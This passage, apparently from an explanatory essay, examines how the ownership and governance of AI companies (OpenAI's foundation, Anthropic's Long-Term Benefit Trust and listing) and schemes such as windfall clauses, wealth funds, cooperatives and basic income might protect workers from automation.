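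Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the OpenAI foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He also announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no timetable. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that the stake was worth about $167 billion by the end of 2025 and that the foundation had awarded about $41 million in grants that year. The grants equaled about 0.025% of the foundation's assets, but this comparison is harsh because it had held the shares for only two months.

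Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that control by OpenAI's non-profit foundation "is illusory" because the foundation had never imposed its values on the business. Its board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was chief executive again within days. That episode supports Weissman's conclusion, since it suggests the board may be unable in practice to use its legal power to dismiss a chief executive. The foundation also grows richer as OpenAI's profits rise, so if customers pay for automation, the foundation gains from it too.

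### Anthropic: a trust and seven founders

Anthropic's founders thought that the duties of a benefit corporation were not enough, so they changed who elects the company's directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors in such a company, which gives directors a strong incentive to put shareholders' finances first.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a single special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has an equal say in how to vote it, according to Mint, so any four of them can decide. Ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9%.

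Anthropic described this arrangement in its October 2026 prospectus and kept it when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company sold shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic had told investors its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors were evidently still willing to buy a stake in a company they could not control.

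The Trust has less power than one might expect from its four seats. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, though it could elect directors who would. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus on his blog, thezvi, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Employees hold special votes on such decisions, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company only after enough founders have left.

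The arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders from impatient shareholders, but the company must still pay its bills. By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It has enough cash to cover a shortfall for a while, but in the long run it has to sell a very large amount of AI to employers, many of whom want to spend less on salaries.

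### Has either form protected a job?

As far as published accounts show, neither company's board has withheld or redesigned a product because it would replace workers. The safeguards were mostly designed for other dangers, and OpenAI's committee, for example, reviews safety and security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems are safe and under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He listed economic disruption as a risk but made no similar promise about jobs.

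The people who hold power in these structures were not chosen to represent workers either. Anthropic looks for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. A trustee could care about clerks, but clerks have no vote on who becomes a trustee. In some German companies, by contrast, workers elect a third of the supervisory board.

Benefit corporations could still matter if a future board wanted to protect jobs, because shareholders would find it harder to stop the board. But the company would lose customers if no other company did the same, because the insurance office could buy its software elsewhere.

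### Public, cooperative and common ownership

O'Neill and colleagues want to separate AI development from profit altogether. They suggest turning the leading companies into collectively owned non-profits, or creating a national or international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics organisation. They also want to govern AI as a global commons, a resource that its users share under rules they help make. Small versions of these ideas already exist.

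| Owner | Example | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Public institutions | Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025 | 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), trained on 15 trillion pieces of text |
| A cooperative | READ-COOP, which runs Transkribus, a service that transcribes historical handwriting | More than 200 members, including archives, universities and individuals |
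| A research community | BLOOM, a language model that about 1,000 researchers built and released in 2022 | 176 billion parameters, trained with about €3 million of computing time on a French public supercomputer |

These projects work, but none rivals the leading companies. Mint reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $2 million an hour. At that rate, BLOOM's computing grant would have lasted less than two hours, and CERN's annual budget of over a billion Swiss francs would have lasted about a month. The comparison exaggerates the cost of building a model, because much of Anthropic's spending goes on answering customers' requests rather than on training, but the gap is still very large.

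Governments could close the gap. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic has to pay within a year is about 3% of what US public insurance programmes spend on health care. A cooperative would find it harder, because its members would have to supply the money or borrow it. It could sell shares with few votes, as Anthropic did, but it would then have to earn the return that buyers expect.

Public bodies also don't need the most powerful model for every purpose. O'Neill and colleagues favour "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, over agents that act alone. A tool that helps a mechanic find a fault may need far less computing power than a system meant to do any job. But building the mechanic's tool wouldn't stop a private company from selling airlines the Automator, the imaginary tool that lets them operate without trained mechanics.

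Ownership also affects how employers use AI. O'Neill and colleagues think that cooperatives would help reduce job losses from automation. Suppose the ten people in the insurance office own it and earn $60,000 each, and software that costs $60,000 a year takes over three of their ten jobs. A conventional rival would dismiss three people and cut its costs from $600,000 to $480,000. The cooperative could instead keep all ten members and have each work 30% fewer hours. If the rival passed its whole saving on to customers, the cooperative would also have to keep its total costs to $480,000, which would leave $42,000 for each member after paying for the software. Everyone would keep a job at the same hourly pay but earn 30% less, because a cooperative can share the loss among its members but can't prevent it while rivals compete on price.

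A commons has less influence on employers. Anyone can download BLOOM, and its licence forbids various harmful uses but not replacing staff. A state-owned laboratory could refuse to supply employers that replace staff, but it would also concentrate power. Drago and Laine want no single company, government or group to monopolise AGI, because people would have no recourse if its leaders were corrupt. O'Neill and colleagues' answer is what the political scientist Elinor Ostrom called polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies share control. That is hard to reconcile with their suggestion of one international laboratory, unless other institutions could overrule it.

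### Sharing the income

Governments or companies could share out the AI laboratories' earnings without changing who owns the laboratories. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profit above 0.1% of world output. In one illustrative version, a company would give away 1% of its profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of its profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

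The obligation would begin when a company's annual profit reached $118 billion, which is 0.1% of world output at $118 trillion. A company that earned $2 trillion in a year would give away about $175 billion, or $22 for each person in the world. The promise's main attraction is that it costs little to make now, because most companies will never earn that much. But a company with such profits might be powerful enough to break it.

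Anthropic announced something similar in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the company would put 5% of its shares into a fund, and its board could add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the listing price, the first 5% would be worth about $55 billion. If the company's value rose by 50% and the board added the 2%, the fund would be worth about $115 billion.

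Anthropic said the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations" and might address issues such as AI's effects on the labour market, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. But the plan needed shareholders' approval, and the fund would be a company owned by Anthropic rather than an independent non-profit, as The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* notes. People who lost their jobs could not demand anything from it.

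Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, recommended giving the shares directly to the public. This is a version of universal capital holdings, in which everyone owns assets that pay an income. The United States has started on a very small scale by putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% annual growth, each deposit would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

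Public wealth funds hold the assets collectively. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Norway's much larger fund supports public services instead of paying dividends. The next table compares what different schemes would pay one person in a year.

| Scheme | Assumption | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | Pays out 4% of $55 billion a year to all US adults | About $8 |
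| Windfall clause | One company earns $2 trillion, and everyone in the world gets an equal share | About $22 |
| Alaska's dividend | Actual payments in most recent years | $1,000 to $2,000 |
| Norway's fund | Pays out 3% of $300,000 per person | $9,000 |
| A basic income | $1,000 a month | $12,000 |

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In the layoff-trap model, it would not change how much firms automate. It could still prevent poverty if governments could afford it. Giving $1,000 a month to every US adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output.

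Whether the basic income is affordable depends on how productive AI becomes. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, owners' income rises by about 33% of what the economy would have produced without AI, and a tax of a little under a third of that increase would pay for the basic income. In their modest scenario, owners' income rises by only about 1.2% of that output, so taxing away the whole increase would pay for about 12% of the basic income. A generous basic income would therefore be easiest to fund if AI replaced many people, and much harder to fund if AI harmed a smaller group without making the economy much richer.

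The same is true of shared ownership. In the example based on Restrepo's model, 100 workers earned $100 a day each while the economy produced $1 million a day, almost all of it from computing. If those workers jointly owned 10% of the computing, each would receive another $990 a day. They would need to own their share before computing became so valuable.

### What people do with the money

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no overall effect on employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have worked less, while local spending of the dividend may have created jobs for others. The dividend is too small to live on, so the result does not show how many people would work on a full basic income.

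OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation, tested a larger payment. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report on 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 who received $50 a month for comparison. Those with the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and the share who were in work or looking for it was 2 percentage points lower. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, but including the payments they were about $9,900 a year better off.

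Participants used the time mostly for leisure and did not move into better jobs. A companion study found that stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these benefits had disappeared by the second. The trial is good evidence that most people keep working when they receive $1,000 a month, and that money alone may not make them feel better for long. It is weaker evidence about a world without jobs, because participants could return to work whenever they found it, most people around them were working, and they knew the payments would end.

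### Why income may not be enough

O'Neill and colleagues worry that a basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum", though they include a basic income among their policies. They point out that people who lose their jobs tend to participate less in their communities and have poorer health and lower self-esteem. Some of that harm comes from losing the salary, which a basic income would replace, and some may come from being unemployed while others have jobs. Unemployment might carry less shame in a society where few people worked.

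O'Neill and colleagues mention retired people, who often turn to friends, learning, caring for others and civic life when they no longer define themselves by a job. However, most retired people chose roughly when to stop working and can look back on a career, while a 25-year-old who never finds work has neither advantage.

They prefer a job guarantee, under which the government would use the gains from AI to pay for work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support and restoring damaged land. This could give people colleagues and a purpose as well as money. But if a machine could do the work better, some participants might see their jobs as pointless, and pointless tasks are the ones workers most want to give up. The guarantee would work best for jobs that people value because a person does them.

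Neither a government salary nor a basic income would restore the political influence that people lose when nobody needs their work. O'Neill and colleagues argue that redistributing income leaves wealth, and therefore power, as unequal as before. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut the state's annual dividend to residents to about half of what the usual formula set. Alaskans could protest and vote against him, and the state still needed many of them as workers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues warn about governments that no longer need their citizens as workers.

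Shares are somewhat safer for recipients than a yearly payment, because a government would have to take away property rather than just reduce a budget. Shares can also carry votes, but Anthropic's ordinary shareholders cannot outvote its founders. If everyone in the country received such shares, they would gain income but not control of the company.

### Drago and Laine's programme

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine aim to keep people powerful rather than compensate them for losing power. They want people to be able to create economic value and displace existing elites well after AGI arrives. They adopt differential technological development, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It means speeding up the technologies that make a good outcome more likely instead of speeding up or slowing down everything.

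Drago and Laine would begin by averting catastrophe. If an AI system or its users could cause a deadly epidemic or a devastating cyberattack, governments would have a strong reason to put all advanced AI under central control. Drago and Laine would instead strengthen society's defences first, because wide access to powerful AI would be dangerous without them. They would then spread AI widely, especially tools that ordinary people control and can use to earn a living. Finally, they would strengthen democracy, so that institutions that no longer need people economically still answer to them.

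Competition could defeat efforts to keep people economically relevant. Suppose an AI system handles 100 insurance claims a day for $30, and a clerk who costs $100 a day helps it handle 110. She adds 10 claims, but for the same $100 the office could rent enough AI to handle another 333. It would keep her only if she added at least that many. Giving her an AI system of her own wouldn't change the comparison, because her income would come mainly from the system rather than her work. To receive that income, she would need to own the computing it runs on, or a share in someone else's.

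Drago and Laine themselves argue that rivalry forces states to adopt whatever competes best. If so, the objection is stronger, because a tool that helps people would also have to outperform the technology that replaces them. They reply that people can still decide which of the possible technologies to build. That would help where several approaches work almost equally well, but much less if full replacement were far cheaper, since a single company or country could build it and others would have to follow.

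Even so, spreading AI could be worthwhile for political reasons. If thousands of organisations owned capable systems, a ruler would find it harder to seize them all. Citizens and journalists could use AI to examine government contracts or organise opposition, even if they were no more productive than a machine.

Strengthening democracy depends least on market success, since people who lose their jobs can still vote. But governments have more reason to listen while they still rely on people's taxes and work, so voters who want public funds, shared ownership or limits on automated policing would do better to demand them before AI takes over much of that work.
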